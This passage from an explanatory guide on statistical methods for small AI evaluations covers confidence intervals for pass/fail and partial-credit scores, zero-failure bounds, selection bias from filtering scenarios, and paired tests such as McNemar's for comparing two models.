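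The analyst's choice of which effects to treat as random also determines what the result applies to. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models that answered the same set of yes/no questions about each of 200 research papers. Its GLMM has a random effect for each paper but a fixed one for each question, so its conclusions extend to other papers of the same kind but not to other questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) has a random effect for each prompt, to account for the same prompts recurring under several test conditions.

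### Where the super-population comes from

Survey statisticians faced the same choice of targets when interpreting censuses. A census counts everybody, so it has no sampling error as a record of the population on one day. In *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, Deming and Stephan (1941) argued that a census is nevertheless only a sample when people use it for scientific generalisations or decisions, because they are using data about the past to make inferences about the future. The historical survey *Sample survey theory and methods* credits Deming and Stephan with the distinction between "enumerative" uses of data, which describe the units counted, and "analytic" uses, which go beyond them. Statisticians sometimes call analytic results estimates for a superpopulation. Valliant (2025) dates the formal estimation method to a 1963 paper by Brewer, though a 1953 textbook by Cochran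 had already mentioned one of its models.

The difference appears in a standard formula. If a survey draws n units at random from a finite population of N, the variance of its average as an estimate of that population's mean is

(1 − n/N) × S²/n

where S² is the variance among all N units. When n equals N, this is zero. The analytic estimate has no such reduction, since its population has no limit. The formula is useful to an evaluator who can afford only 30 scenarios from a benchmark of 100. If the evaluator picks the 30 at random and wants to know the score on the full 100, the between-scenario part of the variance falls by 30%, and the random draw has really taken place.

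Economists have asked what a standard error means when the data cover the entire population. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) gives the example of a population of ten people, each of whom either receives a treatment or does not. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the average effect remains uncertain even with data on all ten. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017) extends this idea to regression. AI evaluations avoid this problem because both models can attempt every scenario. The only uncertainty left about the fixed set comes from variation between runs, and more runs can reduce it as far as the budget allows.

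Edmund Coleman raised this problem in 1964 for the words used in psychology experiments, and Herbert Clark named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell Coleman's thought experiment in *Can We Count on LLMs?*. One researcher believes that people do better on some task with nouns than with verbs, and another believes the opposite. Both are wrong, because there is no difference across the whole language. Each picks a few nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. By chance, the first researcher picks easy nouns and the second picks hard ones, so both find a statistically significant result. Each could replicate that result with new participants as long as the words stayed the same, because their tests account for chance in the choice of people but treat the words as fixed.

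False positives can become very common as a result. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended one. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that social psychologists still seldom allowed for the choice of test materials, such as the photographs of faces in a study of prejudice. They attributed this partly to the demands of older statistical methods, and proposed mixed models that treat both the participants and the materials as samples. NIST's GLMMs are also mixed models.

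Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found that researchers should have treated the pictures or words as a sample in 63 of 100 randomly chosen brain-scanning experiments. They knew of no such study that had fully done so. When they re-analysed several datasets, they found that the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200% in most of them.

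In their simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, allowing for the choice of stimuli reduced the standardised effect (the estimate divided by its uncertainty) by 67% on average with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, but by only 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli. Adding participants made the standard method more overconfident, just as adding runs does in the table above. When the simulated stimuli did not differ at all, the correction still reduced the standardised effect by about 18% with 16 stimuli, but not with 32.

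### Objections to the imaginary population

Nobody drew the scenarios at random. Miller says to "suppose" a super-population, which he calls "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2012) warns that inference from convenience samples, meaning whatever data were at hand, is risky, and that statistical technique achieves little without a good understanding of how the data arose. It also objects that the imaginary population is close to circular, because it is whatever population would make these data a random sample. The problem is much older than AI evaluation. Sterba (2009), writing about psychology, asks whether researchers can draw statistical inferences from nonrandom samples and, if so, to what population.

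One reply is that the interval is conditional, and that evaluators can state the condition. They could say that the result holds for scenarios that this team would write to this brief and keep after this filtering. This population is narrower than "office work" or "dangerous behaviour", but it still extends beyond the scenarios tested. For Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, which kept 46 of 120 candidate tasks, the description would include the rules for discarding the other 74. Readers can then judge how closely the population resembles the situations they care about.

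Even a perfect random sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of the words "mango" and "peach". They randomly generated 500 lists for each version of the task, so the sampling was as random as the theory requires. With 20-item lists, the model was right 48.2% of the time, with a conventional margin of about 4 points. Accuracy rose to 76.2% when they reworded the request without changing its meaning. It fell to 29.6% when they kept the original wording but replaced the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra". Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin is only a lower bound on the uncertainty if anything else that affects accuracy could vary.

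Critics of the super-population could instead use an interval for the fixed-set mean. That interval requires no assumption about how the scenarios arose, but it does not cover other scenarios, and readers will usually apply the score to those too. Using it for a general claim means assuming that another team's 30 scenarios would have given the same average. That assumption is harder to believe than random sampling, and it produces narrower intervals. The usual interval, which treats the scenarios as a random sample, is better for a general claim, even though it probably still understates the uncertainty.

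The usual formula can occasionally overstate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of scenarios. If the brief requires five scenarios in each of six categories of risk, any other team would also write five in each. The differences between categories then don't add chance variation, but the formula counts them as if they did. In a related dispute among psychologists, Schuurman (2011) summarises Raaijmakers's argument that researchers often match their word lists carefully instead of drawing them at random, and that good matching removes much of the bias Clark described. Model comparisons on the same scenarios are perfectly matched in this sense, since neither model can get an easier list. However, the gap between the models can still vary between scenarios, so another set could give a different result.

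### Scenarios chosen for their results

A biased choice of scenarios is a more serious problem than a vaguely defined population. Authors may keep a staged situation because some model did something alarming in it, or discard tasks that an earlier model already passes. Both practices change the average score, though they can be sensible, since a benchmark that every model passes is of little use.

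Suppose that a team has a large pool of candidate scenarios, and that their difficulty for an existing model is uniform, so the model would average 50% over the pool. The team runs the model once on each candidate and keeps only those it fails. A scenario with pass probability x survives with probability 1 − x, so the model's true average on the survivors is

(1/2 − 1/3) / (1/2) = 1/3

A new model might have the same average as the old one over the whole pool but do badly on different scenarios. If its scores across scenarios are unrelated to the old model's, it still averages 50% on the scenarios the filter kept. It would then seem 17 points better than the old model only because of the filter.

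No confidence interval corrects for this filtering. The old model's interval would be about 33% ± 17 points with 30 surviving scenarios and 33% ± 1.7 points with 3,000. The larger evaluation gives a more precise estimate for scenarios that the old model once failed, but that estimate is almost certainly wrong for the whole pool. A GLMM or clustered standard errors would have the same problem. The team would have to avoid the filter, or also report the score on a random sample of candidates set aside before filtering. Human judgement of difficulty may be a poor substitute for the filter, since the GPQA-Diamond writers' labels only weakly matched how difficult the questions were for the models.

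### When only the fixed set matters

Wang gives two cases in which nobody needs to generalise beyond the questions tested, so the variation between runs is the only uncertainty that matters. One is a driving-theory test with published questions, where the aim is to learn those questions. The other is a list of important open problems, such as whether P equals NP, where the aim is to solve those particular problems. Wang argues that for most evaluations people care about the ability behind the score, so the uncertainty should also include the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

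Wang suggests that the example of open problems may explain why researchers accept very small agent evaluations. If a model solved one famous problem, nobody would complain about a sample size of one, because success by luck was so unlikely. But an evaluator learns almost nothing from a failure on such a problem, since everyone expected it. Once models solve some of the problems and fail others, the score is an ordinary average and needs the usual statistics. Wang adds that long, difficult tasks currently yield only a pass or a fail after a great deal of work. As evaluations become smaller and harder, Wang expects that evaluators will probably need to extract more information from each task, such as how the model reached its solution.

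Similarly, if an agent in a safety evaluation emails a password to the wrong person in one staged scenario, that run shows that the agent can do so under those conditions. Estimating how often this would happen in ordinary office work still requires a population of scenarios.

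## Calculating an interval for one model's score

The normal approximation gives model A, which passed 24 of 30 scenarios, a 95% interval from about 66% to 94%. This interval looks reasonable, but the approximation becomes less accurate as the score approaches 0% or 100%. Safety evaluations often produce scores near these extremes because most models behave well in most scenarios.

### How the normal approximation fails near the ends

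LangChain published a test in which an agent must spell out a string using 26 tools, one for each letter of the alphabet. Bowyer and colleagues plotted 95% intervals for several models' scores on the test's 20 questions. The normal-approximation intervals for GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B extended below 0% or above 100%. Elsewhere in the plot, the normal-approximation interval had zero width.

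Both faults come from the formula for the standard error, √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). The interval leaves the range when the share of failures (or of passes) is above zero but below

1 / (1 + n/1.96²)

With 20 questions this limit is 16%, so the interval extends above 100% if the model fails one, two or three. A model that passed 19 of 20 would get an interval from 85% to 105%. With 30 questions the limit is 11%, so the same is true for one to three failures. With no failures, the standard error is zero.

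Cutting the interval off at 100% removes the impossible values but leaves two problems. The standard error depends on the score, so a lucky run of passes raises the score and makes it look more precise. The interval is also symmetric, which does not match the possible errors. If a model's population mean is 95%, its observed score can be at most 5 points too high but much more than 5 points too low.

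A somewhat larger evaluation can have the same problem. *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how models adapt to a user's state, had people rate 90 safety cases for Claude and found three failures. The normal approximation would give an interval of −0.4% to 7.0% for the failure rate. *PresenceBench* instead reports an exact interval of 0.69% to 9.43%.

### Three better intervals for pass/fail scores

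If the scenarios are independent random draws with one run each, the number of passes follows the binomial distribution. With population mean μ, the probability of exactly k passes in n scenarios is

C(n, k) μ<sup>k</sup> (1 − μ)<sup>n−k</sup>

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k scenarios out of n. This holds even if some scenarios are much harder than others, because a scenario drawn at random still has an overall probability μ of ending in a pass.

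The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, still uses the bell curve but calculates the standard error differently. It takes each possible value of μ in turn and works out the standard error that evaluations would have if that value were true. The value stays in the interval if the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors:

|s̄ − μ| ≤ z √( μ(1 − μ)/n ), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in μ, and its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

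[ s̄ + z²/(2n) ± z √( s̄(1 − s̄)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For model A, the limits are 62.7% and 90.5%. At μ = 62.7% the standard error would be 8.8 points, and 1.96 times that is the distance from the lower limit to A's score of 80%. At μ = 90.5% the standard error would be 5.4 points, so the upper limit is closer to the score than the lower limit is. The middle of the interval is 76.6%, the pass rate A would have if the evaluator added about two imaginary passes and two failures. This pull towards 50% keeps the interval between 0% and 100% and stops it from shrinking to a single point.

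The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, from 1934, uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is the value of μ at which 24 or more passes would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its upper limit is the value at which 24 or fewer passes would have a probability of 2.5%. In symbols, for x passes:

Σ<sub>k=x…n</sub> C(n, k) μ<sub>low</sub><sup>k</sup> (1 − μ<sub>low</sub>)<sup>n−k</sup> = 0.025

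Σ<sub>k=0…x</sub> C(n, k) μ<sub>high</sub><sup>k</sup> (1 − μ<sub>high</sub>)<sup>n−k</sup> = 0.025

Solving these equations with software gives an interval of 61.4% to 92.3% for A. Statisticians call this interval exact because its coverage is at least 95% for every n and every μ. Coverage is usually above 95% because the number of passes must be a whole number, so the probability of a miss is rarely exactly 5%. The interval is therefore a little wider than necessary.

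The *uniform-prior Bayesian interval* starts from a different idea. Before seeing any results, the analyst treats every value of μ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Bayes' rule then multiplies this flat prior by the probability of the observed results. After x passes and n − x failures, the updated distribution of μ (the posterior) is

Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x)

This posterior distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 whose height is proportional to μ<sup>x</sup>(1 − μ)<sup>n−x</sup>. For A it is Beta(25, 7), and its middle 95% runs from 62.5% to 90.4%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range has a 95% probability of containing μ, if the analyst accepts the prior.

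| Method | 24 of 30 passed | 30 of 30 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 65.7% to 94.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 62.7% to 90.5% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 61.4% to 92.3% | 88.4% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 62.5% to 90.4% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

For model A, the choice of method moves the limits by only a few points. The choice matters much more for a perfect score, where the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width and the other methods give intervals that include failure rates above 11%. The Bayesian interval stops just short of 100% because it leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end. An analyst could instead use the 95% of the posterior with the highest density, which runs from 90.8% to 100%.

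Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide in practice. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also chooses Wilson for pass/fail scores, based on simulations. Wilson is a good default for an ordinary capability score. When somebody will rely on the limit as a safety claim, Clopper-Pearson's coverage guarantee is probably worth the extra point or two of width.

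### When no scenario fails

Safety evaluations often report that a model never misbehaved. Suppose an agent handles 30 scenarios without leaking anything. The observed failure rate is zero, but the evaluator wants to know how high the true rate p could be.

A model with failure rate p gets through n independent scenarios without a failure with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 and solving for p gives

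p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

If a model misbehaves in none of 30 scenarios, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its misbehavior rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup>, or about 9.5%. A model with no observed failures could therefore still misbehave almost one time in ten.

The *rule of three* is a shortcut for the same calculation. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

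p ≈ 3/n

| Scenarios, none failed | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

The shortcut always slightly overestimates the upper bound, so it is conservative. Evaluators can also use it to plan how many scenarios to run. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, they need about 300 scenarios with no failures, and for 0.1% they need about 3,000. If the model fails one of 30 scenarios, the exact upper bound is 14.9%, compared with 9.5% if it fails none.

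The 9.5% bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on the upper side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit after 30 clean scenarios is 11.6%. Either is correct, but evaluators should state which one they report. A one-sided Wilson limit would be 8.3%, which is too low to guarantee 95% coverage. A model with a 9% failure rate passes all 30 scenarios 5.9% of the time, so the Wilson limit would fall below the true rate more often than the allowed 5%.

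Lower failure rates are even harder to rule out. A model that misbehaves 2% of the time has a 55% chance of showing no misbehavior in 30 scenarios. In an office where the agent handles 1,000 such jobs a day, a 2% rate would mean about 20 incidents daily.

Extra runs of the same scenarios help less than the formula might suggest. If each of the 30 scenarios has five clean runs, using n = 150 in the formula gives a bound of 2.0%, which is valid for the fixed-set mean, the average failure rate on these 30 scenarios. The safe bound for the population mean is still 9.5%, because the model might fail every time on a few scenarios that nobody wrote and never on the rest. Related scenarios also reduce n. If the 30 were variants of only six templates, n would be 6 and the safe bound would be 39%.

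Evaluators may also want to estimate a model's failure rate on a single prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) first ran each prompt three times per model at temperature 0. For several models, a large majority of prompts showed no failure. The paper warns that this means only that no failures were observed in a small number of runs. Even if the three runs were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate for a prompt with no observed failures would be 63%, and runs at temperature 0 are usually nearly identical.

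The Bayesian method gives a similar answer with the uniform prior. After 30 clean scenarios, the posterior for the failure rate is Beta(1, 31), with a 95% upper bound of 9.2%. But the prior can strongly influence the bound when there are no failures in the data. An evaluator who believed beforehand that failures were rare might choose the prior Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5% and would lower the bound to 5.9%. This prior has the same effect as adding 18 clean scenarios that nobody ran, so a reader who doesn't share the evaluator's belief has no reason to accept the lower bound.

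### Scores with partial credit

The binomial distribution does not apply to fractional scores, which come from graders that give partial credit and from pass/fail evaluations that average several runs of each scenario. Methods for fractional scores also work for a rubric grade g from 1 to 5 if it is first converted to (g − 1)/4, which ranges from 0 to 1.

The most familiar choice is the *t-interval*, which takes its cut-off from the t distribution, here with n − 1 degrees of freedom:

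s̄ ± t × SE

With 30 scenarios the cut-off is 2.045. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval is the average ± 11.2 points, compared with ± 10.7 for the normal approximation.

The t-interval is exact if the scores follow a bell curve. Its exactness relies on the spread of the scores being independent of their average, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. Scores bounded between 0 and 1 often violate this condition, since their average can be close to 1 only if nearly all of them are. The interval can also extend beyond the possible scores. For example, thirty scores with an average of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.15 give a 95% interval of 0.894 to 1.006.

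One remedy is to calculate the t-interval on a *logit scale*, which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The logit of an average s̄ is ln(s̄/(1 − s̄)), the log odds used in NIST's mixed models. The usual calculation converts the average rather than the individual scores, because a score of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite logit. The standard error has to be converted too:

ln( s̄/(1 − s̄) ) ± t × SE / ( s̄(1 − s̄) )

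The analyst then converts each limit L back into a score with 1/(1 + e<sup>−L</sup>). In the same example, the logit of 0.95 is 2.94 and the converted standard error is 0.58, so the limits are 1.77 and 4.12, which convert back to 85.4% and 98.4%. This interval stays between 0% and 100% and extends further below the score than above it, as is appropriate for a score near 100%.

Arawjo recommends this method for continuous and rubric scores and has built it into evalstats, a Python library. The logit calculation fails if every score is 1, so evalstats uses the Clopper-Pearson interval in that case. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

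The *bootstrap* resamples the observed scores thousands of times and averages each resample. The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these averages as the limits. The interval stays within the range of possible scores and can be asymmetric. But the bootstrap can only reuse observed scores, so if no scenario went badly, no resample will contain a bad score. If all 30 scores are equal, the interval has zero width. More elaborate versions adjust the percentiles for skewed scores or add a little noise to each draw.

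Chandrahas's evalci uses the bootstrap for continuous scores, in either the percentile version or one that corrects for bias and skew. But Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, because they were too narrow in most of the simulations. With 30 scenarios, the logit t-interval seems the better choice.

### Intervals with a guarantee

Suppose a model scores 0 on 5% of scenarios and 1 on the rest, so its population mean is 0.95. The chance that 30 random scenarios include no failure is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 21%. Every score is then 1, so the t-interval has zero width and misses the population mean. This alone limits the interval's coverage to 79%. The percentile bootstrap interval misses the mean in the same 21% of evaluations.

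The Clopper-Pearson fallback works here only because all the scores are identical. Suppose the model's scores vary slightly around a mean of 0.90 on the scenarios it can handle, and it scores 0 on the other 5%. Its population mean is 0.855. In the 21% of evaluations without a failure, the scores might have a standard deviation of 0.03, which gives a t-interval from about 0.89 to 0.91. This interval misses the population mean, but the fallback does not apply because the scores vary, and the error cannot be detected from the data.

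*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) defines guaranteed coverage as reaching the stated level for every distribution of scores on the range and every sample size. The t-interval and the bootstrap do not meet this standard. Some other methods do, assuming only that scores stay within the range and that scenarios are sampled independently at random. Because of the second assumption, these methods do not protect against a badly chosen set of scenarios.

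The oldest is based on *Hoeffding's inequality*, from 1963. For scores between 0 and 1, the probability that the average is at least d away from μ is no more than 2e<sup>−2nd²</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for d gives the interval

s̄ ± √( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) )

With 30 scenarios, the Hoeffding interval is ± 24.8 points. Narrowing it to the ± 11.2 points of the t-interval above would take about 147 scenarios. The width doesn't depend on the scores, because the formula allows for the most variable case, in which half the scores are 0 and half are 1. In both examples of a model with rare failures, the Hoeffding interval contains the true mean even when no failure appears in the sample.

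*Empirical Bernstein* intervals try to be narrower when the scores vary little. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the population mean exceeds the average by no more than

√( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where V is the variance of the observed scores. The first term shrinks when the scores are similar. The second is an allowance for having estimated V, and it falls quickly as n grows. With 30 scenarios it is still far too large. A two-sided 95% interval needs δ = 0.025 on each side, which makes the second term alone 35 points, more than the whole Hoeffding margin. With a standard deviation of 0.3, this method becomes narrower than Hoeffding's only from about 475 scenarios.

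The *betting* method is more useful for small samples. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, imagine a gambler who bets against each possible value m of the population mean. For each m the gambler starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a stake λ before seeing each score. When the score s<sub>i</sub> arrives, the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(s<sub>i</sub> − m)

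If m is the true mean, the average of s<sub>i</sub> − m is zero, so no strategy can make money on average. The probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%. If it reaches 20, the analyst rules out that value of m. The values that remain form the 95% confidence set.

A gambler who thinks the mean is higher than m could stake all their capital on each score, with λ = 1/m. Each score of 1 then multiplies the capital by 1/m, so after 30 perfect scores it reaches 20 if m is 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> = 90.5% or less. This lower limit of 90.5% on the mean is equivalent to the zero-failure bound, an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate. But a single score of 0 would reduce the capital to 0, and the gambler could not rule out any value of m. Staking half the capital each time gives a lower limit of 82.6% after 30 perfect scores, or 78.7% if one of the 30 scores is 0.

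Waudby-Smith and Ramdas set the stakes from the average and variance of the scores so far. To get a two-sided interval, they split the capital between a bet that the mean is higher than m and a bet that it is lower. In their simulations, the intervals were much narrower than Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein intervals even with small samples, especially when the scores varied little and were skewed. There is no formula for the limits, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes, so a computer has to try many values of m. The result also depends somewhat on the order of the scores, so the evaluator should fix that order in advance.

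Unlike the other methods here, betting with suitably chosen stakes keeps its guarantee even if the evaluator checks the interval after every scenario and stops as soon as it is narrow enough. This could save a lot of money when each run of an agent takes hours.

The next table compares the methods on two sets of 30 scores. The betting interval splits the capital equally and stakes half of each part on every score.

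| Method | Average 0.80, standard deviation 0.3 | All 30 scores equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| t-interval | 69% to 91% | 100% to 100% |
| t-interval on a logit scale | 67% to 89% | 88% to 100% (Clopper-Pearson fallback) |
| Hoeffding | 55% to 100% | 75% to 100% |
| Empirical Bernstein (Maurer and Pontil) | 29% to 100% | 65% to 100% |
| Betting | depends on the individual scores | 79% to 100% |

Other guaranteed methods are tighter than Hoeffding's. Anderson's bound (1969) starts with a band around the observed distribution of scores that probably contains the true distribution. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest average of any distribution that fits inside the band. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) proves that Anderson's interval is never wider than Hoeffding's. The proof also shows that if the lowest observed score is 0.6, the margin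 above the average is at most 40% of Hoeffding's. A high lowest score does not shrink the margin below the average, because the sample may have missed lower scores. Phan and colleagues developed a bound at least as tight as Anderson's, which becomes the Clopper-Pearson bound when scores can only be 0 or 1.

After 30 perfect scores, no method with a 95% guarantee can give a one-sided lower limit above 90.5%. For example, a model that passes 90.6% of scenarios would produce 30 perfect scores slightly more than 5% of the time, so a limit above 90.6% would be wrong too often for that model.

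For most partial-credit scores, a guaranteed interval is probably too wide to be useful with 30 scenarios. The evaluator can often get the protection without the extra width by reporting both the average, with a logit t-interval, and the number of outright failures, treated as a pass/fail score with its own Clopper-Pearson limit. For the model that averages 0.90 when it does not fail, the report would show an average of about 90% and that up to 9.5% of scenarios could still end in complete failure.

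## Calculating a paired comparison of two models

In the invented example, A passed 24 of 30 scenarios and B passed 18. Their Wilson intervals overlap (63% to 91% and 42% to 75%), but overlap is a poor test of whether the gap could be due to chance. Each interval allows for these 30 scenarios being unusually easy or hard, but an easy set would have helped both models. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which compares several ways of prompting models, advises readers to rely on paired tests rather than overlapping intervals because each separate score was uncertain by 15 to 25 points either way. A paired test uses the paired difference, which is A's score minus B's score on the same scenario.

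### Why pairing helps

If the two models had run on separate random sets of n scenarios, the variance of the gap between their averages would be

( Var(s<sub>A</sub>) + Var(s<sub>B</sub>) ) / n

When they run on the same scenarios, the variance is

( Var(s<sub>A</sub>) + Var(s<sub>B</sub>) − 2 Cov(s<sub>A</sub>, s<sub>B</sub>) ) / n

Each score is a scenario mean x plus run-to-run noise ε. The noise is independent between the two models, so Cov(s<sub>A</sub>, s<sub>B</sub>) equals Cov(x<sub>A</sub>, x<sub>B</sub>). This covariance is positive if the models tend to score low on the same scenarios. If B's scenario means were always ten points below A's, the choice of scenarios would add no uncertainty to the gap.

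Miller gives an example in which each model's scenario means are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the two models' means have a correlation of 0.5, and scores don't vary between runs. Each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24. He states that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9 (before dividing by n). This seems to be an error, because his formula gives 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, a cut of half. When the two variances are equal, the proportional cut equals the correlation between the scores.

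Pairing helps less when each model runs each scenario once and is scored pass/fail, because random variation between runs weakens the correlation between the models' scores. With the same scenario means, each score has a variance of 1/4, and pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 1/2 to 5/12, a cut of a sixth. With five runs per scenario, the cut would be 36%. Repeated runs therefore make pairing more effective, as well as reducing the variance directly.

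Pairing can also increase the variance if the two models' results are negatively correlated, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. This could happen if each developer trained its model against the misbehaviour that the other overlooked. The larger, paired standard error is then the correct one.

To calculate the paired standard error, the analyst takes the n differences d<sub>i</sub> and applies the general formula for a single average:

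SE<sub>paired</sub> = √( [ Σ (d<sub>i</sub> − d̄)² / (n − 1) ] / n )

Somebody who has only the two standard errors and the correlation r between the models' scores can get the same result from

SE<sub>paired</sub> = √( SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2 r SE<sub>A</sub> SE<sub>B</sub> )

Miller therefore asks evaluators to publish the correlation along with the gap and its standard error. If the scenarios come in clusters, his clustered formula also applies to the differences.

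### The normal approximation and the t-test

The unpaired calculation ignores the matching. By the pass/fail formula, A's standard error is 7.3 points and B's is 8.9, so the standard error of the gap is √(7.3² + 8.9²) = 11.5 points. The gap of 20 points is 1.73 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.083. (Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would make it 0.089.)

In the paired calculation, seven differences are +1, one is −1 and 22 are 0. Their mean is 0.2 and their squared deviations add up to 6.8, so the standard error is √(6.8/29/30) = 0.088, or 8.8 points. The gap is now 2.26 standard errors, and the p-value is 0.024. Pairing cuts the variance by 43% because the models' scores have a correlation of 0.44.

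The *paired t-test* uses the same ratio of 2.26 but compares it to a t distribution with 29 degrees of freedom, which raises the p-value to 0.031. Neither method is exact here, because the differences take only three values and are far from normally distributed.

### McNemar's test and the discordant pairs

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the eight discordant pairs. If the two models have the same population mean, scenarios that only A passes are as likely as scenarios that only B passes. Each discordant pair is then like the toss of a fair coin. The other 22 scenarios, where both models got the same result, give no evidence about whether the coin is fair, so they do not affect the p-value.

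The *exact* version calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 in eight fair tosses. There are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible sequences. One of them gives all eight to A and eight give seven to A, and the same number favour B, so

p = 2 × (1 + 8) / 256 = 0.070

The *chi-squared* version replaces the coin-toss probabilities with a bell curve. With b scenarios that only A passes and c that only B passes, it calculates

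χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 36/8 = 4.5

which gives a p-value of 0.034. This is close to Miller's method. The difference is that McNemar's formula estimates the variance on the assumption that the true gap is zero, which puts 8 in the denominator, whereas Miller measures deviations from the observed gap and gets 6.8.

A *continuity correction* subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring, to bring the result closer to the exact test. Here it gives 25/8 = 3.125 and a p-value of 0.077. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), for example, still uses this version.

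The *mid-p* version of the exact test counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction. A 7-to-1 split has probability 8/256 in each direction, so removing half of each lowers the two-sided p-value by 8/256, to 10/256 = 0.039.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) includes a medical example with the same split. Doctors tested the airways of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed over-responsive airways and one recovered. The four versions of the test give the same p-values as for A and B, although this example has 21 children and the comparison of A and B has 30 scenarios.

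### An interval for the gap

A p-value that ignores the scenarios where the models agree is of limited use alone. A split of 7 to 1 would give the same p-value in an evaluation of 300 scenarios, but the gap would be only 2 points. A confidence interval for the gap has to take all the scenarios into account.

Miller's interval, the gap plus or minus 1.96 paired standard errors, runs from 2.7 to 37.3 points. It has the same faults as the normal approximation for a single score. If the models agreed on every scenario, its width would be zero. Newcombe (1998) warns in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* that such an interval can go outside the possible range, and that the "exact" alternative can be effectively one-sided. The exact method takes the Clopper-Pearson interval for A's share of the discordant pairs and converts it into a gap. This assumes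 that any other evaluation would also have exactly eight discordant pairs. If all eight had gone to A, the interval would run from 7.0 to 26.7 points, with the observed gap as its upper limit.

Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, propose a simple correction. The analyst adds one imaginary scenario that only A passes and one that only B passes, and then uses the ordinary formula:

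p<sub>1</sub> = (b + 1)/(n + 2), p<sub>2</sub> = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub> ± 1.96 √( [ p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> − (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)² ] / (n + 2) )

For A and B, p<sub>1</sub> is 8/32 and p<sub>2</sub> is 2/32, so the interval is 18.75 ± 18.25 points, or 0.5 to 37.0. The additions pull the estimate towards zero and keep the width above zero, so if the models had agreed on all 30 scenarios, the interval would be −8.7 to +8.7 points. OCBE-UiO's *The Wald confidence interval for the difference between paired probabilities*, a software manual page from Oslo biostatisticians, gives an interval of 1.3 to 50.8 points for the 21 children. The split is the same, but the interval is wider because there were fewer children than scenarios.

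| Method | p-value | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired normal approximation | 0.083 | −2.6 to 42.6 |
| Miller's paired normal approximation | 0.024 | 2.7 to 37.3 |
| Paired t-test | 0.031 | 1.9 to 38.1 |
| McNemar, chi-squared | 0.034 | |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.039 | |
| McNemar, exact | 0.070 | |
| McNemar, continuity correction | 0.077 | |
| Bonett-Price | | 0.5 to 37.0 |

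### Why the verdicts differ

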